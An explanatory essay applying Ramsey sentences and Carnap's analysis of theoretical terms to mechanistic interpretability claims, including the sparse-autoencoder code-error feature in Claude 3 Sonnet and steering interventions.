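# Ramsey sentences and interpretability: what claims about unnamed neural network features assert beyond their effects

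## What counts as hidden and what counts as observable in a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. Many of its results are claims that something exists inside a network. A well-known example is the claim that Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in March 2024, contains a feature for errors in computer code. A feature, in this sense, is a property of the network's internal numbers that stands for something or does a job. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported this feature and experiments on when it is active and the effects of changing it.

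Nobody has seen a neural network's features directly, and physicists were once in a similar position with electrons and fields. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) proposed stating the factual claims of a theory about such things by dropping their names and saying only that something plays the part the theory describes. Philosophers call the result a Ramsey sentence. Writing one requires first deciding which words describe what people observe. That decision is awkward for a neural network because researchers can inspect every number in it but still have to infer the features.

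### The code-error feature

The first test used a short Python function that adds two arguments, "left" and "right", but misspells the second as "rihgt". The feature became active at the mistake. It was also active on the same bug in C and Scheme, but inactive when "rihgt" appeared in an English request for walking directions, so it was not a general typo detector. Templeton and colleagues also found it active on code errors other than typos, including division by zero, invalid inputs to functions, array overflows and false assertions such as 1==2.

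All of that concerns what activates the feature. To test whether the feature has any effect, the researchers intervened, which means they set part of the network's activity to a chosen value and let the computation continue. When they gave the model bug-free code and held the feature at three times its maximum value, the model produced an error message for a program that would have run. When they gave it buggy code and pushed the feature far below zero, it produced the result the program would have given without the bug. In one variant it also rewrote the function correctly, though this depended on details of the prompt. The researchers did not show that the feature covers every kind of coding error, and they suspect that many features together do so.

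Someone could accept all of these results and still wonder what the word "feature" adds to them. It may add nothing, in which case the claim is shorthand for the list of results. Or the model may have an internal part that these experiments detected and that would also show up in experiments nobody has run yet. Both readings fit all the evidence so far.

### Activations, directions and neurons

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to this list, which researchers call the residual stream. A layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which transforms the list at a single position.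 Training fixes the network's weights, which then stay the same for every input. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at a given layer for a given input, so it changes with the text.

An activation of D numbers is a point in a space with D dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of proportions among the numbers, and an activation can extend along it a lot, a little or not at all. Much interpretability work assumes that concepts correspond to directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature more broadly, as a geometric structure among the activations that predicts a concept's presence and causally influences it. They also warn that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of several structures behind refusal, or only part of one.

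Neurons, the individual units inside the MLP blocks, were the obvious first candidates for features, but many of them respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gives the standard example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Each neuron then takes part in many features.

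Researchers have several tools for studying directions that don't align with any single neuron. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activation. If it succeeds, the activation contains that information, but the network may not use it. In steering, the experimenter adds a direction to the activation, or fixes the direction's strength, and observes the output. A circuit is a part of the network's computation, made up of components or features and the flow of information between them. Anthropic (2025) describes its approach as identifying features first and then the circuits through which they interact, so any doubt about the features also applies to the circuits.

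### The sparse autoencoder

The code-error feature came from a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation of the first as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. With slightly simplified notation, the equation that Templeton and colleagues use is

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here x is the activation, a list of D numbers after a simple rescaling, and x̂ is the autoencoder's approximation of it. The autoencoder learns b, also a list of D numbers, and adds the same b for every input. F is the number of items in the dictionary, and each dᵢ is one of those items, a list of D numbers and so a direction in the activation space. The coefficient fᵢ(x) is how much of item i goes into the sum for this activation. The sum runs over the whole dictionary, but most coefficients are zero.

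A second formula gives the coefficients:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

The list eᵢ holds D learned weights. The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching number in x and adding the products. The term cᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero.

Training penalises the squared difference between x and x̂, which favours accuracy, and the total size of the coefficients, which favours using few items. The researchers choose a number that sets the balance between the two penalties. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million items. On average, fewer than 300 items were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained.

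Templeton and colleagues call the items in the autoencoder's dictionary "features". "Latents" is a safer term, because it is disputed whether these items are also features of the model.

### How a latent gets its label

Training uses no labels for code, bridges or any other subject. When it ends, the code-error latent is item 1,013,764 in the smallest dictionary, which Templeton and colleagues write as 1M/1013764. To describe a latent, someone collects the passages on which it is most active, and a person or a language model reads them and proposes what they have in common. Because there are millions of latents, a language model usually does this. In the standard procedure that Barez and colleagues describe, another model is then given only the description and predicts how active the latent will be on new text. A good match between predicted and actual activity supports the description.

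Templeton and colleagues took four latents with straightforward descriptions and had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well about a thousand activating examples for each latent fitted its label, on a scale from 0 to 3. Examples that activated a latent strongly fitted its label very well, and those that activated it weakly fitted less well. For instance, the latent labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. They found it harder to measure how reliably a latent is active when its supposed concept is present.

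The post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming a latent after its strongest examples creates a false sense of security, because most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already noted in their paper that weak activations fit the labels less well and that the largest activations affect behaviour most. This partly answers the objection for steering. But a reader commenting on the post points out that small activations also matter to the model's predictions, and that if "code error" fits only the largest values, switching the latent off would damage other abilities too.

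A label based on the inputs that activate a unit can also miss the unit's effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output towards "John" when the prompt concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John.

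### Why features stay theoretical when every number is readable

Electrons were hypothetical because nobody could observe them directly. Anyone with access to a neural network can print every weight and activation, but that still leaves open how to divide up the numbers.

The same activation can be split into parts in more than one way. For example, the two-number activation (3, 1) is three parts of (1, 0) plus one part of (0, 1), but it is also two parts of (1, 1) plus one part of (1, −1). Both sums are exact, so measuring the activation more carefully will not favour either. Preferring shorter sums does not settle the choice, since a dictionary that happens to include (3, 1) needs only one part.

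In a real network, whether particular axes are special depends on where in the network they are. Inside an MLP block, a nonlinear operation acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neurons' own axes some special status. The code-error latent comes from the residual stream, where, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation singles out particular axes. Someone could rotate the residual stream's whole coordinate system and adjust the neighbouring weights to match without changing the computation.

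Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how best to carve a network "at its joints", and they argue that the joints are not simply its architectural parts. A sparse autoencoder divides the network by a rule that combines accuracy with a penalty on the coefficients, but people chose the rule, the penalty strength and the dictionary size. These choices affect the results. Templeton and colleagues, for example, found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Even when all the choices are fixed, retraining can produce a noticeably different dictionary. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to present latents as "one valid approximate decomposition" and not as the true features.

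Individual neurons, which the field gave up as its unit of analysis, are also a serious rival decomposition. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence of tangled neurons, including the cat-and-car neuron, and should study the network's own units instead of a second model's. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, support this with evidence that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them, and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

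It is unsettled how few of its neurons a model needs on each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

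Neurons and latents are different units. For 82 percent of the latents that Templeton and colleagues sampled from their smallest dictionary, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation with the latent above 0.3. Two researchers could therefore describe the same numbers in different units and each do useful work. "Feature" is a theoretical term in an ordinary sense, because it belongs to a way of organising those numbers that people have to argue for.

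### Carnap's line and three places to draw it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Reconstruction of Scientific Theories* recounts that Carnap saw a continuum from direct sensory observation to very indirect methods of measurement, with no natural line between the observable and the unobservable. Philosophers tend to reserve "observable" for words like "blue" and "hot", while physicists also apply it to a temperature of 80 degrees, because a simple instrument gives the reading. Terms can also become observational as instruments improve, as "virus" and "molecule" did. Carnap called the placement of the line "highly arbitrary", but he still thought the distinction useful. People draw the line to suit a purpose, and for that purpose they treat the meaning of the observation terms as settled. The theoretical terms get only a partial meaning, through the laws that connect them with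 each other and with the observation terms.

For neural networks, there are at least three reasonable places to draw the line between what is hidden and what is observable. This division applies Carnap's approach to the kind of evidence found in interpretability papers, though neither he nor those papers set it out.

The narrowest observation vocabulary covers only outputs on ordinary inputs. In this vocabulary, we can report that Claude 3 Sonnet predicts an error message when given the function with "rihgt" in it, but the claim that a latent was active at the time is part of the theory. Anyone who can use a model but not inspect its internals, including most users of commercial models, is limited to this vocabulary. It also sets the most demanding test of a feature claim, because two networks can produce the same outputs through different internal computations.

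A wider vocabulary adds outputs under interventions, so the made-up error message and the missing one both count as data. To report them, an experimenter has to say what was changed, but can do so without the word "feature". For example, the report might say that when this list of numbers is added to the activation at the middle layer, the model prints that text. It is a further claim that the intervention worked because it strengthened the model's own representation of a coding error.

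The widest vocabulary includes the activations themselves and the weights. In this vocabulary the latent is no more theoretical than an average, because the second formula above defines its value outright. Anyone with the activation and the autoencoder's weights can work out how active 1M/1013764 is on a given token by multiplying, adding and replacing a negative result with zero. Two claims about the latent are still theoretical: that it stands for code errors, and that it is a unit of Claude 3 Sonnet's own computation and not just of the autoencoder that Anthropic trained on it. People who agree on the latent's exact value can still disagree about both claims.

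## How Carnap removes theoretical names from a theory

Theoretical terms such as "electron" and "feature" get their meaning from the theory that uses them, so a sentence like "Electrons have negative charge" both gives information about the world and helps explain what "electron" means. Carnap separated these two functions by splitting a theory into one sentence that states all the theory's factual claims and another that only fixes how people use the names. Frank Ramsey had worked out the factual sentence some thirty years earlier.

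### Ramsey's paper and Carnap's rediscovery

Ramsey was a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who died in January 1930, aged 26. He wrote *Theories* in 1929, and it came out in 1931 in a collection edited by Richard Braithwaite. According to *Ramsey's Ramsey-sentences* (2009), philosophers mostly ignored the paper until the 1950s.

Ramsey starts with some facts, which he calls the primary system, and a theory that explains them using new terms, which he calls the secondary system. In his example, the facts are one person's experiences: seeing blue, red or nothing, feeling their eyes open or shut, and stepping forwards or backwards. The theory adds three places in a ring. The first is always blue, the second alternates between blue and red, and the third is blue or red according to a law that nobody has discovered. With open eyes, the person sees the colour of the place they are in. Axioms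 describe the places, and a "dictionary" connects them to the experiences.

Ramsey left the new terms undefined and wrote the whole theory as a claim that there are some things, α, β and γ, for which the dictionary and the axioms hold. He noted that Russell, Whitehead, Nicod and Carnap all seemed to think it possible and necessary to define the places in terms of the experiences. He worked out how to do this and found that the definitions were complicated and partly arbitrary. They would also cause trouble as soon as the theory grew. The theory has no law for the third place, so a definition might make it red whenever nobody has observed it to be blue. If someone then discovers that its colour follows a cycle, the theory needs only one more axiom, but that axiom is false under the old definition.

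Carnap read Ramsey's idea, forgot it and later reinvented it. Psillos (2000), in *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*, tells the story from Carnap's letters. At a conference in Los Angeles in 1955, Carnap presented the "existentialised" form of a theory as a recent idea of his own. Herbert Bohnert, who was at the conference, later recalled that he had thought of the idea himself and explained it to Carnap in a letter. Carnap could not find the letter but gave him the credit anyway. Probably in the summer of 1957, Carnap read the rest of a paper by Carl Hempel and came across a reference to Ramsey. He looked up the passage in his copy of Ramsey's book and found it "neatly underlined by myself".

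In *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, Hempel (1958) asked why science needs theoretical terms if its aim is to connect observations with one another. He compared two ways of doing without them. The logician William Craig had shown how to build a set of postulates that uses only observational words and has the same observational consequences as the original theory. Psillos thinks this theorem gave Carnap his idea. But Craig's set is always infinite, and Hempel judged it unmanageable in practice. The other method, Ramsey's, produces what Hempel called the Ramsey sentence. This sentence is only slightly longer than the theory it replaces, but it needs a stronger logic, one that allows statements about "some property" as well as "some object".

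In 1958 Carnap published in German a short account of his own use of the Ramsey sentence. He presented it in English at Santa Barbara on 29 December 1959, in a lecture called "Theoretical Concepts in Science". He never published the lecture, but Psillos printed the transcript four decades later.

### Building the Ramsey sentence

Suppose people in a village are falling ill, and a doctor proposes this theory:

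- Everyone who drinks from the well carries the germ.
- Everyone who carries the germ gets a fever.
- Everyone who carries the germ gets a rash.

Anyone can check who drinks from the well and who has a fever or a rash, so "drinks from the well", "has a fever" and "has a rash" belong to the observation vocabulary. "Carries the germ" is the only theoretical term, because nobody has seen the germ. We will assume that these three sentences are all the doctor says about what it means.

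The first step in building the Ramsey sentence is to join all the theory's postulates with "and" into one long sentence, Th[T₁, …, Tₙ], where T₁ to Tₙ are the theoretical terms. The sentence also contains observation terms, but the notation omits them because they will not change. The germ theory has one theoretical term, G ("carries the germ"), so its sentence is Th[G].

Next, replace each theoretical term with a variable, using a different variable for each term. The germ theory becomes "everyone who drinks from the well has X, and everyone who has X gets a fever and a rash". This is a form with a blank in it. It is neither true nor false, because X doesn't stand for anything yet. The last step turns it back into a claim by putting "there is a property X such that" in front. In symbols, with ∃ for "there is", the general result is

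$$R(\mathrm{Th}):\quad \exists X_1 \ldots \exists X_n\; \mathrm{Th}[X_1,\ldots,X_n]$$

Without the word "germ", the theory about the village becomes the claim that there is some property such that everyone who drinks from the well has it, and everyone who has it gets a fever and a rash.

"There is a property" works like "there is a person". You can check whether someone in a village has a fever by going through the villagers until you find one who does, and you can check a Ramsey sentence by going through the properties in the same way. Ramsey says that his variables should be "taken purely extensionally", which means that all that matters about a property is which things have it, so a property of villagers amounts to a group of villagers.

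Suppose there are six villagers. Only Ann and Ben drink from the well. Ann, Ben, Cleo and Dan have a fever, and Ann, Ben, Cleo and Eve have a rash. Finn has neither symptom. Each person is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible groups, including the whole village and the group with nobody in it. A group fits the doctor's description if it includes both drinkers and everyone in it has both symptoms. Two groups fit, one made up of Ann and Ben and the other of Ann, Ben and Cleo, so the Ramsey sentence is true. Anything that satisfies the description is called a realiser, so this theory has two.

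The Ramsey sentence would be false if Ben had no rash, because none of the 64 groups would then fit. It can be false only because the first postulate connects the germ to something observable that comes before the symptoms. Without that postulate, the empty group would always fit, and the sentence would be true no matter how healthy or ill the villagers were.

Hempel's own example has two theoretical terms, "white phosphorus" and "has an ignition temperature of 30°C". According to the theory, white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, burns the skin, and has an ignition temperature of 30°C. Anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame in air above 30°C. The Ramsey sentence states that there are two properties related in these ways to each other and to the observable signs, and two properties that nothing has would make it true. Hempel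 pointed out that the theory has no observational consequences except logical truths, though someone who finds all the signs in a sample can still use it to predict inductively that the sample will catch fire.

Hempel wrote that a Ramsey sentence avoids hypothetical entities "only in letter", because it still asserts that there are things of the kind the theory describes, and Carnap accepted this. But the sentence gives very little information about what kind of thing fills the role. If a second doctor replaced "carries the germ" with "is under the curse" throughout the theory, the Ramsey sentence would be the same. Carnap was content for the variables to range over mathematical objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) explains that, on his account, an electron is a certain distribution of charge and mass over points, each of which is a list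 of four numbers.

### Why the observable consequences stay the same

Carnap calls two sentences "O-equivalent", or observationally equivalent, if the same observation sentences follow from both. The theory and its Ramsey sentence are O-equivalent, and the proof is short.

R(Th) follows from Th. For example, if carrying the germ does what the doctor says it does, then some property does those things. Anything that follows from R(Th) therefore also follows from Th.

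The other direction concerns observation sentences that follow from Th, such as "everyone who drinks from the well gets a rash". This one follows because, according to Th, everyone who drinks from the well carries the germ, and everyone who carries the germ gets a rash. The argument uses only the theory's claims about the germ, so it would work for any other property that fits the description. Since the conclusion doesn't mention the germ either, it also follows from R(Th), the claim that some property fits.

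The same reasoning applies to any theory with finitely many postulates, however many theoretical terms it has. An observation refutes the theory if and only if it refutes the theory's Ramsey sentence.

### Talking about the germ without its name

Ramsey's sentence works well for stating a whole theory but badly for saying something about one patient. The doctor can't say "Cleo carries the germ", because the name "the germ" is no longer available. "Cleo has X" is incomplete, because X is only a blank. "There is an X that Cleo has" is too weak, because any property of Cleo's would make it true. The doctor must instead repeat the whole theory and add the claim about Cleo at the end: there is a property X such that everyone who drinks from the well has X, everyone who has X gets a fever and a rash, and Cleo has X.

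In *Theories*, Ramsey compares such claims to the sentences of a story that begins "Once upon a time", which have no complete meaning outside the story. He takes the meaning of an added claim to be the difference it makes to what the whole theory implies about the facts. If the doctor adds "Dan carries the germ", the theory implies that Dan has both symptoms. Dan has no rash, so the doctor should not add the claim.

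Carnap was more concerned about the inconvenience. His example was a newspaper report of yesterday's temperature in Santa Barbara. Without the word "temperature", a physicist would have to write out perhaps twenty existential quantifiers (the "there is" phrases) and all the postulates of the theory before giving the number.

This translation also creates a logical problem. The long sentence ending "and Cleo has X" is true because the group of Ann, Ben and Cleo fits the description, and the one ending "and Cleo does not have X" is true because the group of Ann and Ben fits it too. They don't contradict each other, since each may be about a different property. But scientists treat "Cleo carries the germ" and "Cleo does not carry the germ" as contradictory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that translating them this way would break the rules of classical logic. Ramsey's answer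 was to keep a whole argument inside a single "there is", just as readers can reason about a character without knowing who the character really is, provided they don't mix up two stories. This rule is sound, but it makes every statement about the germ depend on everything else anyone has said about it.

### The Carnap sentence

Carnap had a further reason to keep the names. Philosophers call a sentence analytic if its meaning alone makes it true, as with "no bachelor is married", and synthetic if its truth depends on the facts. Carnap thought science needed this distinction, but Hempel had almost persuaded him that nobody could draw it in the language of a theory. For instance, the doctor's second postulate is partly a prediction about fevers and partly an explanation of what "germ" means, and there is no obvious way to separate the two.

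Carnap's solution was to stop sorting the postulates one by one and divide the theory as a whole. The synthetic part is the Ramsey sentence. The analytic part is a conditional that philosophers now call the Carnap sentence:

$$C(\mathrm{Th}):\quad R(\mathrm{Th}) \rightarrow \mathrm{Th}$$

For the village, it means that if some property fits the doctor's description, then carrying the germ fits it. The arrow is a weak "if … then", so the whole sentence is false only when the part before the arrow is true and the part after it is false. There are three cases.

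| Case | R(Th) | Th | C(Th) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Carries the germ" stands for a group that fits, such as Ann, Ben and Cleo | true | true | true |
| Some group fits, but "carries the germ" stands for another one, such as Dan alone | true | false | false |
| Ben has no rash, so no group fits | false | false | true |

Th entails R(Th), so R(Th) is true whenever Th is. The two parts are both true exactly when the theory is true, so together they are logically equivalent to it. Carnap had divided the theory's existing content differently. He stressed that he was not proposing a new theory or asking physicists to give up the usual way of writing one.

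To show that the Carnap sentence adds no factual claims, he also removed the theoretical names from that sentence. In the village example, the result is "there is a property Y such that, if any property fits the description, Y does". This is true whatever the villagers are like. If some property fits, let Y be that property. If none does, the "if" part is false and any Y will do. So the Ramsey sentence of the Carnap sentence is a truth of logic. Since a sentence and its Ramsey sentence have the same observable consequences, the only observation sentences that follow from the Carnap sentence are logical truths.

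Carnap called C(Th) analytic because it restricts only what the theoretical names stand for. His rule is that if there are any realisers, the names stand for one of them. In the table, C(Th) is false only where some group fits but "carries the germ" stands for a different group. Everyone's health could be the same in that case as in the case where the theory is true, since the only change is in what the phrase stands for.

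This assumes that the theory is the only source of the term's meaning, which people can reject. Suppose the doctor had already used "the germ" for a bacterium seen under a microscope, and Dan turns out to be its only carrier. The doctor would then have discovered that the theory is false of this bacterium, even though some other property fits the description. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, in standard semantics, R(Th) can be true while Th is false, so C(Th) does not count as analytic. When a term already has a meaning, Carnap's instruction to interpret it so that the theory comes out true looks arbitrary. The instruction is much easier to accept for a word that had no use before the theory.

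Hempel and the philosopher W. V. Quine called the proposal ingenious, but neither accepted that it made the distinction worthwhile. They replied that scientists may give up any statement when the evidence goes against it, including one that Carnap labels analytic. Psillos argues that this misses Carnap's point. Carnap had said since 1937 that every rule of a scientific language was open to revision, even the rules of logic. By "analytic" he meant a statement's status within one language, and when a scientific revolution replaces that language, people have to redraw the distinction in the new one. This seems a fair answer to the objection as Quine and Hempel put it. It also makes the distinction less important, since calling a sentence analytic no longer gives anyone a reason to keep it.

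### Whether this is the only way to divide a theory

Carnap showed that his two sentences have the properties he wanted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on Carnap, John Winnie showed in 1970 that other pairs of sentences can have them too, and that requiring "observational vacuity" of the Carnap sentence leaves only one way to divide the theory.

The germ theory shows why a further condition might be needed, though the example is not Winnie's. Here is a rival to the Carnap sentence: "If some property fits the description, carrying the germ does, and if none does, nobody carries the germ." Together with R(Th), this is still equivalent to Th, because the extra clause matters only when R(Th) is false. On its own, the rival has no observable consequences, since "carries the germ" can always stand for some group that makes it true. It looks like a harmless convention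 about what to say when a name is empty.

The rival sentence can be combined with the doctor's first postulate, that everyone who drinks from the well carries the germ, which also implies nothing observable on its own. Suppose that no property fits the description. Then the rival sentence implies that nobody carries the germ, and the postulate implies that nobody drinks from the well. But in that case the group with nobody in it fits the description, which contradicts the supposition. So some property does fit, and it follows that everyone who drinks from the well gets a fever and a rash. The supposed convention has helped to produce a medical prediction that the postulate does not imply alone. Carnap's original sentence never adds observable consequences when combined with another consequence of the theory.

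Lutz (2013), in *Choosing the Analytic Component of Theories*, argues against Winnie and William Demopoulos that Carnap's requirements are adequate without strengthening. In the village example, at least, this disagreement doesn't affect the factual part, because both divisions have the same Ramsey sentence. They differ only in which conventions come with the name.

### Naming a realiser without saying which

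The Carnap sentence brings back all the theoretical names together without defining any of them. In the Santa Barbara lecture, Carnap gave explicit definitions of them, which he had long thought impossible. He said he had found the method only a few weeks before and could still hardly believe it.

The method uses the mathematician David Hilbert's epsilon operator. The expression εx F(x) stands for something that is F, if anything is, without specifying which thing. The operator's single axiom is that if anything is F, then εx F(x) is F. Mathematicians often reason this way. After proving that some number has a certain property, they say "let a be such a number" and assume nothing else about a.

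As an example, Carnap let a be the epsilon expression for "n is 1, 2 or 3". It follows that a is not 4, but there is no way to find out whether a is 1. Further facts wouldn't settle it because the expression contains only logical and mathematical terms, and neither would further logic, since the definition doesn't specify which of the three numbers a is.

For a theory with one theoretical term, the definition is

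$$T = \varepsilon X\, \mathrm{Th}[X]$$

In words, T is a property that satisfies the theory. If there are several terms, the operator picks a list of realisers that jointly satisfy the theory, and each term names the item at its position in the list. Logicians interpret the operator with a choice function, which takes any non-empty collection and returns one of its members. There are many such functions, and nothing determines which one is used.

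The Carnap sentence now follows from logic and the definition. By Hilbert's axiom, if anything satisfies Th, then εX Th[X] does, and the definition lets us write T in place of εX Th[X]. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the sound basis the Carnap sentence had lacked. The doctor with the microscope could still reject the definition, but anyone who adopts it must accept the Carnap sentence.

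In the village, "carries the germ" now stands for one of two groups: Ann and Ben, or Ann, Ben and Cleo. Either way, "Ann carries the germ" is true and "Dan carries the germ" is false. Whether "Cleo carries the germ" is true remains unsettled, and examining Cleo won't settle it unless the theory changes. Still, it is a short sentence that contradicts its own negation, which Ramsey's method could not provide. Psillos suggests that this is what appealed to Carnap, since each term now has its own definition.

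Carnap had always said that theoretical terms have only a partial interpretation, so he expected the objection that he was now defining them explicitly. He answered that the epsilon operator is a logical constant whose own meaning is incomplete, so a definition that uses it can be explicit and still leave the term's meaning partly open. David Lewis later replaced "a property that satisfies the theory" with "the property that satisfies it", so that a term names nothing if several properties satisfy the theory. Carnap had not wanted to require a single such property, because he wanted physicists to be able to add postulates later and make the same term more specific.

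This also partly answers Ramsey's complaint that explicit definitions get in the way of a growing theory. Suppose the doctor adds a fourth postulate, that everyone with both a fever and a rash carries the germ. The formula in the definition gets longer, but every realiser of the new theory also realised the old one, so the doctor can keep using the word "germ" without withdrawing any earlier claim that had a settled answer. Only the group of Ann, Ben and Cleo still fits, so it is now true that Cleo carries the germ.

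## Interpretability claims rewritten without feature names

Carnap developed his method for physics, but it needs only a theory and a decision about which words describe what people observe, so it also works on claims about features in neural networks. The researchers who made the claims below did not state them in this rewritten form.

### When only behaviour counts as observable

Suppose a researcher reports that a language model has a "villain feature". The feature is active on every prompt that asks the model to play a villain, and whenever it is active, the model gives a harmful answer. In the narrowest observation vocabulary, which covers only outputs on ordinary inputs, "villain feature" is the only theoretical term.

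Let A be the set of prompts that ask the model to play a villain, B the set of prompts that get a harmful answer, and T the set of prompts on which the feature is active. The sign ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second, so the researcher's theory is A ⊆ T ⊆ B. Replacing T with a variable gives the Ramsey sentence, which is equivalent to something much shorter:

$$\exists X\,(A \subseteq X \subseteq B)\;\Longleftrightarrow\; A \subseteq B$$

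To prove this, first suppose some set X contains all of A and lies inside B. Then all of A lies inside B. Conversely, suppose all of A lies inside B. Then A itself can serve as X, because it contains all of A and lies inside B.

Removing the feature's name also removes the feature from the claim. The only claim left is that the model gives a harmful answer to every prompt that asks it to play a villain, which anyone can test by typing in prompts.

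The doctor's theory about the germ has the same form. Let A be the people who drink from the well and B the people with both a fever and a rash. The Ramsey sentence is then equivalent to "everyone who drinks from the well has a fever and a rash". Any set that contains A and lies inside B is a realiser, so if B has k members outside A, there are 2ᵏ realisers. In the village, Cleo was the only person with both symptoms who did not drink from the well, so k was 1 and there were two realisers. If a thousand other prompts also get harmful answers, the villain feature has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ realisers.

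Adding intermediate features to the explanation makes no difference. If the researcher adds that the villain feature activates a "contempt feature", which produces the harmful answers, the Ramsey sentence becomes "there are sets X and Y such that A ⊆ X ⊆ Y ⊆ B", and A can serve as both X and Y. In a chain of thirty features, A could likewise serve as every set. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *Causal Abstraction*, that any input–output behaviour fits a causal model in which the inputs connect directly to the outputs.

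Interpretability researchers rarely claim that something happens every time, but replacing "every" with "most" makes the rewritten claim imply even less about the model's behavior. Suppose the model gives harmless answers to all 100 prompts that ask it to play a villain, and harmful answers to 1,000 other prompts. Let X be the property of being one of these 1,100 prompts. Every villain prompt has X, and 91 percent of the prompts with X get a harmful answer. So there is an X such that most villain prompts have X and most prompts with X get a harmful answer, even though no villain prompt gets one.

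### What a shared name adds

The name matters more once there are two findings about the same feature. Suppose a second researcher studies the villain feature and finds that it is active on every prompt that quotes a threatening letter, and that the model never includes a safety warning in its answer when the feature is active. Let C be the prompts that quote a threatening letter and D the prompts whose answers include a safety warning. The second theory is that C ⊆ T and that T and D have no members in common.

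Taken alone, this theory, like the first, is equivalent to a claim that doesn't mention X, in this case that no C is D. If C lies inside X and X is disjoint from D, then no C is D. Conversely, if no C is D, then C itself can serve as X. So if each theory has its own "there is", the two together imply only what they imply separately, that every A is B and that no C is D.

The result is different if both theories are about the same X:

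$$\exists X\,(A \subseteq X \subseteq B \;\wedge\; C \subseteq X \;\wedge\; X \cap D = \varnothing)$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the last part of the formula means that X and D are disjoint. Everything in A is in X, and nothing in X is in D, so no A is D. Everything in C is in X, and everything in X is in B, so every C is B. Prompts that ask the model to play a villain should therefore never get a safety warning, and prompts that quote a threatening letter should always get a harmful answer. Neither researcher tested these two new predictions. If all four statements about behaviour hold, the combined set of A and C can serve as X, so the formula asserts exactly those four statements.

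The position of the "there is" therefore matters. In *Theories*, Ramsey required any addition to a theory to go "within the scope of the original" variables. If the second researcher's finding gets its own "there is", it becomes a claim about some feature, possibly a different one, and the two new predictions no longer follow.

The claim "this is the same feature" can also be wrong. If the model gives a harmless answer to one prompt that quotes a threatening letter, both researchers' theories can still be true separately, but they can't be true of a single X. Ramsey warned against adding a statement to a theory just because the theory would still be true with it. He advised also considering whether the statement will fit with what we expect to add later. This applies to a researcher who gives a new latent an old label, because they are then committed to everything that anyone has established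 under that label.

### Why an intervention needs a function of the activations

Steering experiments require the wider vocabulary, which includes outputs under interventions. X then has to be something the experimenter can calculate from the activations and alter. It can no longer be a set of prompts, because "turning up" a set of prompts doesn't specify which numbers inside the network to change.

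Researchers disagree about what kind of thing a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses of "feature" in the field: a single neuron, a direction among the activations, an item in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and a node in a circuit. All four are internal units on which someone can intervene. Any of these kinds could be the range of X, the set of things that may serve as X.

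Geiger and colleagues leave the choice of units open but require an invertible function that translates the network's activations into new coordinates. To set a feature, the experimenter translates the activation, replaces one coordinate's value and translates the result back.

The activation (3, 1) shows why the whole translation matters. It is two parts of (1, 1) plus one part of (1, −1), so setting the (1, 1) feature to zero in those coordinates leaves (1, −1). It is also one part of (1, 1) plus two parts of (1, 0), and setting the (1, 1) feature to zero in those coordinates leaves (2, 0). "Switch it off" therefore means something different in each system, even though the direction is the same. Adding one more part of (1, 1) gives (4, 2) in either system.

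Geiger and colleagues also state two conditions for interventions that set separate parts of a network. The order in which two different features are set should not matter, and setting the same feature twice should leave only the second value. Steering by adding a vector fails the second condition because it shifts a feature's value instead of fixing it, so adding the vector twice moves the activation twice as far. A sparse autoencoder would count as a translation of this kind only if its encoder and decoder were perfect inverses, and in practice some error always remains.

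With X as a function of the activations, the claim that a feature for some concept exists becomes:

> There is an X such that X is high on text that involves the concept, and raising X makes outputs that involve the concept more likely.

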